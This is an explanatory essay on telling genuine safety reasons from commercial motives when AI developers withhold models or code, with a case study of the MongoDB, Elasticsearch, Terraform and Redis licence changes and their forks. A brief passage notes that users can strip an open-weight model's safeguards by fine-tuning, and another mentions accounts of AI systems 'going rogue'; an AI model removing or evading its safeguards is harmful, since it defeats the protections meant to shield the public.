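# Telling genuine safety reasons from commercial motives when AI developers withhold models or code

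## What a stated safety reason is and what counts as evidence about it

Some companies that build software or artificial intelligence publish all of their work, some publish part, and some publish for years and then stop. A company that withholds something usually explains why in public, and AI developers often cite safety, saying that strangers could use the model to do harm. This explanation is the *stated reason*. It can be the whole truth or a small part of it, and outsiders seldom see how the company made the decision.

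*Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* (Redis, 2024) attributes the database company's change of licence to the largest cloud providers, which handled most commercial sales of Redis. Pumfleet's *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* gives "one simple reason: security" for closing the scheduling company's code, since AI tools can now search public code for vulnerabilities. Redis's explanation is easy to believe, because a company gains little by inventing a commercial motive. Cal.com's is harder to accept at face value, because closed code keeps out competitors as well as attackers, whether or not anybody at Cal.com was thinking about competitors.

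### What a developer can hold back

Developers of ordinary software can withhold the source code, the text that programmers write. Software is *open source* when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose, including to compete with its maker. ITPro's *Why Redis license changes aren't the end of the world* explains that under a *source-available* licence, people can read the code and sometimes change it, but typically cannot build a commercial product on it. Redis moved to such licences, aiming them at companies that sell competing products. These licences hinder competitors but not attackers, who can still read every line. Closing the code hinders both, but only from then on, because old copies stay in circulation and anyone may use them to start a *fork*, a separate and competing continuation of the project from its last openly licensed version.

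An AI model's code matters less than its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. A model has *open weights* when anyone can download and run them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of the leading models people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer doesn't release the training data or the training process. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or monitor what they do with it. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but can't withdraw them once people have copied them. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger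 comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Keeping the weights closed also keeps other companies from selling the model. That protection is worth money because customers switch. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites data from one marketplace where the split between open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities.

Developers can also withhold training details, such as the data, code and methods used to build a model. Much of the industry has done so since GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. This secrecy does little to prevent misuse of the finished model, but it slows down anyone trying to build an equal one, whether a hostile government or a commercial competitor.

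Finally, a developer can restrict access to a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers and answers requests sent over the internet. Hosting lets the developer filter requests, ban users, or go further and admit only chosen customers. Anthropic did the last of these in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. This restriction stops criminals who might have evaded the filters. It also stops *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

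These options form a scale. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes release as a series of choices about which parts to release, to whom, for what uses and when. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that the risk of malicious use increases as access widens. Competitors' opportunities increase too, which makes it hard to judge a developer's motives for restricting access.

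### The danger, the remedy and the motive

A stated safety reason can fail in several ways. The danger may not exist. It may be real, but withholding may do nothing to reduce it, for instance because an equally capable model is already free to download. Or the danger may be real and withholding may reduce it, but the company may still have acted for commercial reasons.

Whether the danger is real, whether withholding reduces it, and whether it was the decisive motive are separate questions, but people often confuse them. A critic who shows that the danger was exaggerated may conclude that the company lied, although its staff may have been honestly mistaken. Defenders make a similar error when they treat a real danger as proof of sincerity, since a company can also cite a real danger to justify a decision it made for commercial reasons. A plainly absurd danger is still some evidence of insincerity,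 because it is hard to believe that the company's own experts feared it.

Whether withholding was *justified* depends on the danger, how much withholding reduces it, and what the public loses by going without, but not on the company's motive. Motive helps predict whether the company will also withhold when doing so costs it money, which we should expect if it withheld for safety but not if it withheld for profit.

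### Why "safety or money" is often a false choice

A *decisive motive* is one without which the developer would have decided differently. Identifying it means working out whether a company that withheld a model or code would still have done so if there had been no danger, and whether it would have if there had been nothing to gain commercially.

| | Would have withheld without the business gain | Would have released without the business gain |
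|---|---|---|
| **Would have withheld without the danger** | Overdetermined: either motive was enough, so neither was decisive | Business was decisive |
| **Would have released without the danger** | Safety was decisive | Both were decisive: neither was enough alone |

To illustrate the cells with invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 to a company, in goodwill and new users, and that the company withholds it when the reasons to withhold total more than 10. If the danger counts for 13 and the business gain from withholding for 3, safety decided the matter. If those figures are reversed, business did. If the danger counts for 6 and the gain for 7, the company needed both reasons. If they count for 12 and 15, the decision is *overdetermined*, because either reason alone would have been enough. Only the first two cases give a clear answer to whether the motive was safety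 or money.

Awkward cases, where safety and commercial reasons for withholding are both strong, are probably common among the most capable models, because the two reasons tend to grow stronger together. A model that finds security holes better than any other is dangerous for the same reason that customers will pay for it. Releasing its weights would therefore carry the greatest safety risk and also lose its developer the most business.

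The table also leaves out other motives. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the request of the US government. A company that simply complied with such a request would have withheld its model even with no business gain and no safety concern of its own, so it would fall in the overdetermined cell although neither motive caused its decision.

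### Marginal risk

The most useful idea for assessing the danger and the remedy is *marginal risk*, the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed it to correct studies that showed a model doing something alarming without comparing it with those tools. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if people can find the same information through a web search.

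Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could meet the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had made things worse.

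The method gave quite different answers for different threats. People had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, but open image models could be tuned to depict a specific person and needed little skill or equipment, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged it low. They made that second judgement in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and it now looks much weaker. Pumfleet, arguing for closing Cal.com's code, cites an AI system that found a 27-year-old hole in a BSD operating system and produced working exploits within hours.

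How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on the baseline. It may add a great deal compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with an open model that another developer released last month. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, criticise developers for using different and shifting baselines, which lets the total risk grow while each step looks small. Ten successive releases that each raise the risk by a tenth would multiply it by about 2.6. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the latest version of the company's safety framework lets it cite risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment.

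The same reasoning limits how long a safety reason for withholding can apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a developer that withholds its weights gives the world some months to prepare. That delay may be well worth having, but claiming to provide it is different from claiming to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

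Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk cannot settle whether to release a model. Their method has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. Kapoor's co-authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative. These organisations have a stake in openness, which deserves as much suspicion as a stake in withholding models or code.

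### Costly signals

None of this reveals the company's motive. One tool for judging motives is the *costly signal*, an idea from the study of international politics that was developed to help governments judge whether a rival means what it says. A costly signal is an act whose likely losses would deter someone who did not mean it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) explains that when a sincere sender accepts a loss that an insincere one probably would not, observers can begin to tell them apart. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI.

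The price can fall at different times and on different conditions, which gives four kinds:

- *Tying hands* is a public commitment that costs the sender something only if it goes back on its word.
- *Sunk costs* are spent at the outset and gone, like money for a testing facility.
- *Instalment costs* fall due later, whatever happens.
- *Reducible costs* come at the outset, but the sender can recover them by doing what it promised.

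CSET counted Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot as an instalment cost. Anthropic gave up possible future revenue by holding the model back until another company had released a comparable product. Delay has probably become more expensive since. Willison (2026) quotes Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, who argues that laboratories must earn back a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay cuts into their earnings. Ball was arguing against government limits on release and had reason to stress the expense, but his point about timing is fair.

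Promises meant to tie a developer's hands have a weaker record. In 2026 Anthropic loosened the safety policy under which it had said it would not scale up its models to a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* notes that most of the mainstream press described this as walking back the company's core safety promises. Breaking the promise did bring bad publicity, which Anthropic decided it could accept. A promise constrains a developer very little if the developer can change it unnoticed, since it may then face no consequences at all. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks undisclosed edits to developers' safety frameworks, including one to a passage that first ruled out releasing a high-risk model and later allowed deployment once mitigations had reduced the risk.

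Quek's experiments suggest that small gestures mostly fail to persuade. Three of the four kinds of cost made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured whether observers believed the sender, so they don't show that the belief was justified.

A stated safety reason can serve as publicity, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is very powerful. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study, quotes no company admitting to this, but one practitioner suspected that dramatic accounts of AI behaviour, including accounts of systems "going rogue", may serve investor relations. Caution may also be profitable. In a survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI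 practices are likely to do better financially. This small opinion survey doesn't prove that caution is profitable, but a company's belief that it is would be enough to make its stated safety reason weaker evidence of a safety motive.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't refute the whole idea. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting whatever the company gets back. A developer that delays a model and sells it to nobody in the meantime has given something up, but it has given up less, and possibly nothing, if it heavily publicizes the delay and sells access to a select group of large customers. CSET warns that companies may not calculate these costs as governments do, so an outsider's estimate can be well off.

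### When evidence helps

Evidence about a motive is useful only if it would be more likely under one motive than under the other. Freelance-work websites provide an example of evidence that fails this test. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes platforms where workers could tick a box, at no charge, to show that they were available for 30 or more hours a week. Eventually 88.6% had ticked it, however busy they were, so employers who relied on it learned almost nothing.

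A company that feared the harm its model could do would say the model is too dangerous to release, but so would a company withholding it for profit. The probability of the statement under one motive divided by its probability under the other is called the *likelihood ratio*. When the ratio is close to one, the statement should not change anyone's mind about the company's motive.

The critics' favourite evidence often has the same flaw. Finding that a company made money from withholding a model proves little, because a company that withheld it purely for safety would often have made the same money. Finding that the restriction serves one purpose badly, whether safety or profit, would be much stronger evidence. For example, if Redis had given security as the reason for its new licence, the licence itself would have counted heavily against that claim, because attackers could still read the code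 and only competitors lost anything.

Outside assessments need the same treatment. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that in early audits the developer often chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope of the work and sometimes kept the power to block bad results. A favourable report produced on those terms would probably exist whatever the company's motives were, so it is much weaker evidence about them than an unfavourable report that the company published anyway.

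## Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis: licences changed in the name of sustainability

Between 2018 and 2024, the companies behind four widely used open-source programs moved new versions to source-available licences. MongoDB and Redis are databases, Elasticsearch is a search engine that other software builds on, and Terraform creates servers and networks from instructions in text files. All four companies complained that others sold the software while contributing little to it, and said the new terms would let them keep investing. None cited safety, and they were fairly open about the commercial motive. Enough time has passed to compare their first explanations with what they later did and said.

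### How the licences work

MongoDB changed its licence first, in October 2018. It had used the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), an open-source licence that lets anyone sell the program as an online service. Anyone who runs a modified version on a server must offer its users that version's source code. A cloud company can easily comply by hosting the program unmodified or publishing the few changes it makes. MongoDB (2018) complained that cloud vendors could take all of a project's value and give little back, and that some organisations were testing the limits of the AGPL.

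MongoDB's replacement licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), extends the duty to publish source code from the program to the software used to run it as a service. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* lists management software, user and programming interfaces, and tools for automation, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting. A company that sells MongoDB as a service must release all of this under the SSPL, so that any user could run the same service. To sell such a service, Amazon would have to release the source code for much of the software its cloud business runs on.

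The SSPL forbids nothing on paper, but in practice it comes close to a ban. When MongoDB submitted it to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that approves open-source licences, reviewers worried that nobody could comply with the publishing condition. In *Approval*, Horowitz (2018) responded for MongoDB with a revised text. MongoDB withdrew the licence from review once it was clear that OSI would not approve it. A company that cannot comply can buy a commercial licence from MongoDB, and an essay published by SonarSource points out that a firm that sells exemptions from a licence gains when the licence is frightening.

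HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, chose the Business Source License (BSL), which the database company MariaDB had developed. The BSL lets anyone read, copy, change and redistribute the code and use it for testing. Each company that adopts it can add a clause saying which production uses (real work rather than testing) are also free. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) allows all of them except offering the software to third parties, hosted or embedded in another product, in competition with HashiCorp's paid versions. A bank can therefore run its entire infrastructure on Terraform for free, but a company that sells a service for managing Terraform has to negotiate a licence with HashiCorp.

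The BSL also has an *exit condition*, a stated event or date that ends the restriction. Each version of Terraform moves to an open-source licence, the Mozilla Public License (MPL), four years after publication. No restricted version will do so before August 2027, and by then they will be of little use to a competitor. HashiCorp has still committed itself to an end date, which the SSPL lacks.

### Why one company could decide alone

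An open-source program usually has many contributors, who normally keep the copyright in what they wrote. Elasticsearch had 1,573 contributors, according to the programmer Drew DeVault, quoted in InfoQ (2021). Elastic, the company that runs the project, could change the licence without asking them because they had granted it permission to distribute their work without restriction.

Companies usually obtain such permission through a *contributor licence agreement*, which outside contributors accept before the company takes their code. These agreements matter most under licences like the AGPL, which require everyone else to keep modified versions open. Permissive licences such as BSD and Apache 2.0 already let anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) advises organisations that fear a sudden licence change to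 prefer projects without contributor agreements, ideally ones run by a neutral foundation with staff from several employers.

The old versions stay open, but the company can stop fixing them. MongoDB applied the SSPL to every release after the change, including fixes for older versions. HashiCorp (2023) promised critical security patches under the old licence only until the end of that year, less than five months after the announcement. Redis promised them for longer, until version 9.0. Users who stayed on an open version would therefore stop receiving fixes unless somebody else took over the maintenance.

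### Elastic and Amazon

In January 2021 Elastic announced that it would move Elasticsearch and Kibana, its companion program for charts and dashboards, off the Apache 2.0 licence. Users of the source code could choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own source-available licence. Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* said that cloud providers were selling the software as a service without contributing back, which diverted money that Elastic would have reinvested in it. Shay Banon, Elastic's founder, added that over 90% of new downloads were already under Elastic's own licence, so most users would notice nothing.

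A few days later, Elastic's *Amazon: NOT OK* blamed Amazon for the licence change. Amazon had launched Amazon Elasticsearch Service in 2015, and its chief technology officer had tweeted that the two companies had built it together, which Banon denied. Elastic also believed that Amazon's version contained code that a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial product. Banon explicitly presented Amazon's conduct as the decisive motive, writing that Elastic would never have considered the change if Amazon had behaved differently.

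The new licence only loosely addressed Elastic's complaint about Amazon's use of its trademark. A copyright licence governs what people do with code, and Elastic was already suing Amazon over the name. The new terms also bound every other cloud provider, including Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, with which Elastic said it worked well, though partners may have lost little because they could keep their separate agreements. If the trademark had been Elastic's only problem, it would not obviously have needed a new licence for its code, but it would have needed one if it wanted every large cloud provider to reach an agreement with it.

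Elastic had also promised not to change the licence of its Apache code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, quoted a post of April 2018 in which Elastic said it had not changed that licence, "and we never will". AWS added that Elastic updated the page after breaking the promise. AWS was hardly neutral, but the quotation is damaging whoever repeats it, because it shows that a public promise did not stop Elastic from changing the licence.

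In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option and announced that Elasticsearch was open source again. Banon denied that the company was correcting a mistake. He now wrote that Elastic had changed the licence "knowing it would result in a fork", and that the change had worked. He said Amazon had invested in its own version, OpenSearch, most of the confusion was gone, and Amazon had named Elastic a partner of the year.

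Part of this account is accurate. Banon did complain about confusion in 2021, and in a later update on the licence Elastic was already glad that Amazon's fork and its promise to rename the service would end the confusion. But neither of the January posts presented a fork as expected, let alone welcome. In the first, Elastic complained of attempts to "splinter our community" and said it believed strongly in keeping the community united. Banon said in 2024 that he had always hoped the restriction would be temporary, but neither post mentioned that hope. An exit condition that a company announces only after meeting it is very weak evidence, because nobody could have held the company to it.

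In 2024 Banon wondered whether the AGPL might be enough for a company like his, and cited Grafana, a maker of monitoring software that had moved to it from Apache. Elastic could have done the same in 2021 and stayed open source. It may have judged, as MongoDB had, that the AGPL would not stop Amazon. If so, the difference by 2024 was that Amazon no longer needed Elastic's code, which made the complaint about providers who gave nothing back moot even though none of them was giving more.

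The return to open source was also narrower than the headline suggested. Elastic (2024) applied the AGPL only to the free portions of the source code, not the paid features, and ITPro reported no change to the ready-made versions that most people download.

### HashiCorp and its smaller rivals

HashiCorp's complaint in August 2023 was similar to Elastic's but had a different target. HashiCorp described the cloud providers as close partners and blamed unnamed "other vendors" who used open-source projects for their own commercial goals without contributing anything material. Given these companies' incentives, co-founder Armon Dadgar told Runtime, "I don't think asking them politely is going to change their behavior" (*HashiCorp closes a door*). HashiCorp (2023) advertised "more control over commercialization" in the subtitle of its press release, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding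 its commercial motive.

Not long before HashiCorp changed its licence, its founders had praised the growing role of open source in infrastructure software, in the prospectus for the company's 2021 stock-market listing, according to Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL*. That praise is weaker than Elastic's "never", because the founders did not promise to follow the trend.

The new licence was vague at first. Its original wording, preserved in BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*, barred hosted or embedded offerings "competitive with HashiCorp's products", but did not define "competitive" or limit the restriction to products that HashiCorp charged for. Opponents warned in a manifesto, quoted by Willison (2023), that every company using Terraform now had to wonder whether it was a competitor. More than 100 companies signed, according to Foster and Germonprez, and when HashiCorp did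 not give way, some objectors started a fork, OpenTofu.

HashiCorp did fix some of the wording. Mitchell (2023), in *HashiCorp's New Licensing*, noticed that only the company's FAQ assured customers that a later competing product from HashiCorp would not put them in breach of the licence. The October 2023 text added a version of that assurance to the licence and limited the ban to competition with HashiCorp's paid products. In April 2024 HashiCorp added an example that showed that the ban was still broad. A paid rival service that merely starts Terraform for a customer counts as embedding it, even if the customer supplies the copy.

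These corrections fit the stated aim, because HashiCorp narrowed the wording and kept the part that hurt competitors. A company that wanted to make money from ordinary users would have had reason to leave the wording vague, since a nervous customer is more likely to buy a commercial licence.

In 2024 HashiCorp agreed to be bought by IBM. The sale is only weak evidence that HashiCorp changed the licence to prepare for a buyer. Exclusive control makes a company worth more to a buyer, but a company that meant to stay independent and needed more revenue would have wanted it too. The sale matters more for anyone relying on HashiCorp's goodwill. The company had invited people unsure of their position to write in and discuss exemptions, and the licence page now gives an IBM address for those enquiries. IBM has kept developing Terraform, and *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management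 for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) announces new controls for AI agents that manage infrastructure. IBM has not brought back an open-source licence for new versions.

### Redis and the promise of 2018

Of the three companies, Redis made the clearest promise to keep its licence. In August 2018 the company, then called Redis Labs, restricted the sale of some of its add-on modules. Many people took this to mean that Redis itself was no longer open source. Redis (2018) replied that the core was under the BSD licence "and will always remain BSD". Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the program and writes as antirez, said the same, arguing that Redis should be as available as possible because it was ten years of collective effort and a base for other people's work. The following February Redis (2019) repeated that the core would "always" have the BSD licence, while conceding that this openness sometimes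 worked against its commercial interest.

That concession made the promise more believable because the company admitted what it was giving up. The company had also identified the pressure that would eventually lead it to break the promise. Edge (2018), in *Redis modules and the Commons Clause*, warned that the assurance "may not be ironclad", because a contributor agreement covering at least some of the code might let Redis Labs, or a future buyer, change the licence.

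In March 2024 Redis dropped the BSD licence for all future versions. In its announcement, Redis mentioned a "desire to maintain the BSD license" but not its earlier promise to do so. Cloud providers would now need an agreement with Redis to offer new versions. Microsoft, which intended to keep offering them, supplied a supportive quotation. Redis also began to require a contributor agreement from anyone submitting code.

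Redis also gave a reason unrelated to cloud providers. It said that maintaining an open core and a separate package with the restricted modules had become clumsy, and that one licence for everything would be simpler. This was true, but Redis had created the problem by restricting the modules in 2018 and could have solved it by opening them. It did roughly that in May 2025, when it merged the modules into Redis 8 and offered everything under the AGPL.

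Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, explained the reversal in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025). He wrote that the 2024 change "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, Valkey, but that it had hurt relations with the Redis community. The admission of harm deserves more weight than the claim of success because it goes against the company's interest. Sanfilippo had rejoined the company in November 2024, and LWN quotes him saying that he badly wanted his new code to be open source.

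It is unclear whether a fork was really Redis's goal. In 2024 the company had described a future in which cloud providers signed agreements and paid. Amazon and Google instead took the old code without paying and backed a rival. Trollope could fairly answer that they had at least stopped using Redis's new work free of charge, which was also part of the announcement. But the company would have counted the plan as a success whether they paid or left, so its report that the plan worked is weak evidence of which outcome it wanted.

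Redis's choice of the AGPL in 2025 is also odd, because it had dropped that licence for its modules in 2018. It said then that the AGPL "does not prevent cloud providers (like AWS)" from building managed services, and that some large enterprises refused to use it. The licence had not changed since. The most likely explanation is that the largest hosts had little reason to return to Redis's code once they had invested in Valkey, so Redis had much less to lose by reopening it than in 2024.

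Trollope had joined after the promises of 2018 and 2019. The people who made those promises may have been sincere, but the result was the same for anyone who relied on them. Even an honest promise about the distant future is poor evidence, because someone else may have to keep it.

By late 2026 two of the four programs had an open-source option again.

| Program | Earlier licence | Restricted from | Licence of new versions in late 2026 |
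|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | AGPL | October 2018 | SSPL |
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 | Early 2021 | AGPL, SSPL or Elastic License, at the user's choice, for the free portions of the source |
| Terraform | MPL 2.0 | August 2023 | BSL, with each version passing to the MPL after four years |
| Redis | BSD | March 2024 | AGPL, SSPL or Redis's own source-available licence, at the user's choice |

### Whether the cloud providers were to blame

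The companies' case is worth taking seriously. MongoDB said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade, and HashiCorp put its spending on open-source products at tens of millions of dollars a year. A cloud provider that hosts the finished program avoids most of that expense. Foster and Germonprez list its other advantages as hosting, integration, support and scale, which the original company cannot easily match. For example, a customer who already rents servers from Amazon can add a database to the same bill. The company that writes the software then has to fund development from its remaining sales.

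The claim that the company did most of the work is largely correct for Elasticsearch and Terraform. Foster and Germonprez found that most or nearly all of the contributors were employees of Elastic and HashiCorp, although a company that controls a project also has considerable influence over whose code is accepted. Redis had the weakest claim, because many of its contributors worked elsewhere.

The usual reply is that the companies had agreed to this, because letting other people make money from your code is part of what open source is, as Edge wrote of Redis. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site on Amazon's cloud, argued that Elastic also got a lot in return, including free engineering and testing worth millions of dollars from large users, free marketing, and some of its best features, such as Kibana and Logstash, from the community. On that view, both Elastic and Amazon had profited from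 work they did not pay for, and Elastic objected when Amazon did so more successfully.

Both sides have a point, but the licences' terms are better evidence of motive than the argument over fairness. They mostly secure payment or keep competitors out. If the main grievance had been that competitors contributed nothing, the new terms would probably exempt those who did contribute. HashiCorp's licence has no such exemption. A rival that wrote a fifth of Terraform's code would still be barred from selling it as a competing service, while one that contributed nothing could buy permission. Redis's own licence works the same way. The SSPL does require a kind of contribution, but one so large that hardly any cloud company could make it.

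The claim of "sustainability" can still be true. When Redis spoke in 2019 of "maintaining sustainable business in the cloud era", the word meant that the company earned enough to carry on. In announcements addressed to users, it tends to suggest that the project itself was in danger. Elastic and HashiCorp connected the two meanings by saying that sales pay for development. Sales often do, but the new licences did not require either company to spend more on the code.

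Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, gives a less flattering account of the same motive. Investors see others profiting from the software and press for higher returns, and the company changes the licence in response. Foster counted about 18 such changes since 2018 and quotes the researcher Dirk Riehle, who thinks companies make them once a product has matured and they need the goodwill of open source less urgently. A critic of Elastic, speaking to Data Center Knowledge, called this the "rights ratchet" model, in which a company lets open source create a market and then closes the product. Elastic and Redis have since loosened their terms, which doesn't fit that model, though neither did so until its largest rivals had moved to forks. Accusations of freeriding can be true, but a longer study by Foster and Germonprez, *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), found that they served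 to justify companies' sudden, unilateral rule changes.

### "Open" without open source

The companies drew more anger for how they described the new licences than for wanting money. Foster describes *open washing* as keeping the source code readable and presenting the project as "open" after its licence has stopped being open source. Elastic's title, "Doubling down on open", is the standard example. MongoDB said its users kept "all of the same freedoms" apart from a condition on selling services, and HashiCorp called the BSL "open, free, and source-available".

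The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* called such terms "fauxpen" and said that claiming they brought all the benefits of open source was "deception, plain and simple". The terms differ legally from open source, because open-source licences allow every use and Elastic had said it wanted to restrict one, selling the software as a cloud service. Outside contributors who had written code for a public commons now found it in a proprietary product. The OSI accepted that any company may choose a proprietary licence if its business needs one, so it did not object to the commercial motive.

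Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, accused OSI of attacking Elastic, missing its target and leaving a mess. The companies also clarified their own claims. Within days of the announcement, Elastic stated that the SSPL "is not considered open source". HashiCorp and Redis admitted in their published answers that their new licences did not meet OSI's definition, and both renamed their free versions "community" editions. A careful reader could therefore learn from the companies that the software was no longer open source, but someone who read only Elastic's headline would have believed that it had become more open.

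## What the forks and the accounts showed about those licence changes

Outsiders can check some of what the four companies said. Public code repositories record who wrote each change, so they show whether competitors contributed as little as the companies claimed. Listed companies publish accounts, which show whether they earned more after making their licences stricter. The forks attracted the most attention. They are better evidence of who was hurt than of what the companies wanted, though critics often treat them as proof of bad faith.

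### Who wrote the code

Foster made the most detailed count, comparing Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis before and after their licence changes, along with one fork of each. Foster downloaded the projects' commits (the recorded changes to their code) and identified the contributors' employers. Some employers appeared in profiles or email addresses, and Foster looked for the rest through LinkedIn, web searches and conversations with people in the projects. Because this manual search was slow, it covered only people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and its fork, and at least five for the other projects.

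| Program and period | Company staff above the threshold | Outsiders above the threshold | Those outsiders' share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 67 | 3 | 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year before | 21 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 2 | 1% |
| Redis, year before | 6 | 12 | 54% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Elastic's employees wrote over 95% of the changed lines before and after the new licence, and HashiCorp's wrote at least 90%, so neither company had many outside contributors to lose.

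Redis lost all twelve of its regular outside contributors. Five commits are harder to reach in six months than in a year, but the twelve had averaged about 27 each in the previous year, so the shorter period can't explain why none of them reached five after the change. A few made one to three commits soon after it, probably to finish work they had already started.

Commits are a rough measure, because a corrected typo counts as much as a new feature. Redis employees wrote 80% of the lines added in the year before the change and the twelve outsiders wrote 12%, although a few enormous changes inflated the employees' total. The outsiders included staff of Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, so some cloud companies were contributing to Redis.

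Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, found a milder effect on Redis by counting everyone with even one commit. Of 24 people who had contributed in roughly the four months before the fork, nine contributed nothing in the following year, two slowed down and 13 sped up. Visser wrote this for Percona, which sells support for the Redis fork, but found a smaller effect than Foster did and also found that Redis employees did most of the later work.

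Other projects lost less. In *Before and After the Switch*, Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026) compared the years before and after the licence changes at Terraform, MongoDB, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry, and found no mass departure of core outside contributors. Overall activity mostly held steady or declined modestly, and they suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth.

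The same records offer a crude check on the companies' promise that stricter terms would pay for more development. In Foster's figures, HashiCorp's regular contributors made 971 commits in the year before the change and 1,620 in the year after. Redis's made nearly as many in the six months after its change as in the whole year before. Elastic's made fewer at first, but by 2023–24 they were making about 18% more than before the change. These increases fit the promise, but a company trying to stay ahead of a new fork would also work faster, an explanation Visser considers for Redis. Lumbard and colleagues did not find growth across their four projects, so the evidence for the companies' promise is weak.

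### Who started the forks

Amazon launched OpenSearch in April 2021. In its first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines. Foster found nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change and later worked on OpenSearch, and five of them were Amazon employees. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. By then the share of added lines from Amazon's regular contributors had fallen to 63%, though one person at the software company Aiven wrote most of the lines added by regular contributors from outside Amazon.

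OpenTofu began under the Linux Foundation within weeks of HashiCorp's announcement. None of its contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code. Most of the companies that had signed the manifesto against the new licence left the regular work to others. In the first year, 31 people at 11 organisations did that work. Spacelift accounted for 55% of the lines added and 69% of those deleted, and Env0 and Scalr for much of the rest. All three sell services for managing Terraform, the kind of business HashiCorp's licence restricts.

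Valkey, the Redis fork, had much more experienced developers. The Linux Foundation announced it eight days after the licence change, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In its first six months, 29 people from 10 companies made at least five commits each, and 18 of them had previously contributed to Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) counted 52 people from 13 companies over the full first year, including 22 from Redis. Amazon supplied the most people. Google appeared to have written about two-fifths of the lines added in the first six months, but most of those came from two formatting changes.

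OpenSearch and OpenTofu were therefore largely the work of businesses that the new licences were meant to restrict, and Elastic and HashiCorp could reasonably say that the licences had affected the companies they were aimed at. Cloud companies also backed Valkey, but many of its developers had spent years helping to build Redis and lost it as an open project.

### How the forks were doing in 2026

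All three forks were still active in 2026, which is unusual. *The Post-Valkey World*, written by the analyst firm RedMonk a few months after the Redis fork, explains that the original project had nearly always been more likely to succeed, because forks seldom attracted enough participants quickly. RedMonk thought OpenSearch had had little effect on Elasticsearch by then, partly because no other large cloud provider had joined Amazon.

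Valkey has the strongest evidence of sustained development. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had a slightly higher rate of commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year, and that its lead in active contributors was usually in single digits. Amazon and Google are RedMonk customers and Redis currently isn't, but the finding is more modest than the claims of Valkey's supporters. AWS's *Valkey turns two* puts Valkey's pace of development at nearly double that of Redis. Visser also reports almost double, with an average of 80 proposed code changes a month for Valkey in 2025 and 42 for Redis, but the 42 appears to be an average over 2024 and 2025. Visser's totals for 2025 alone are 865 for Valkey and 537 for Redis, a ratio of about 1.6.

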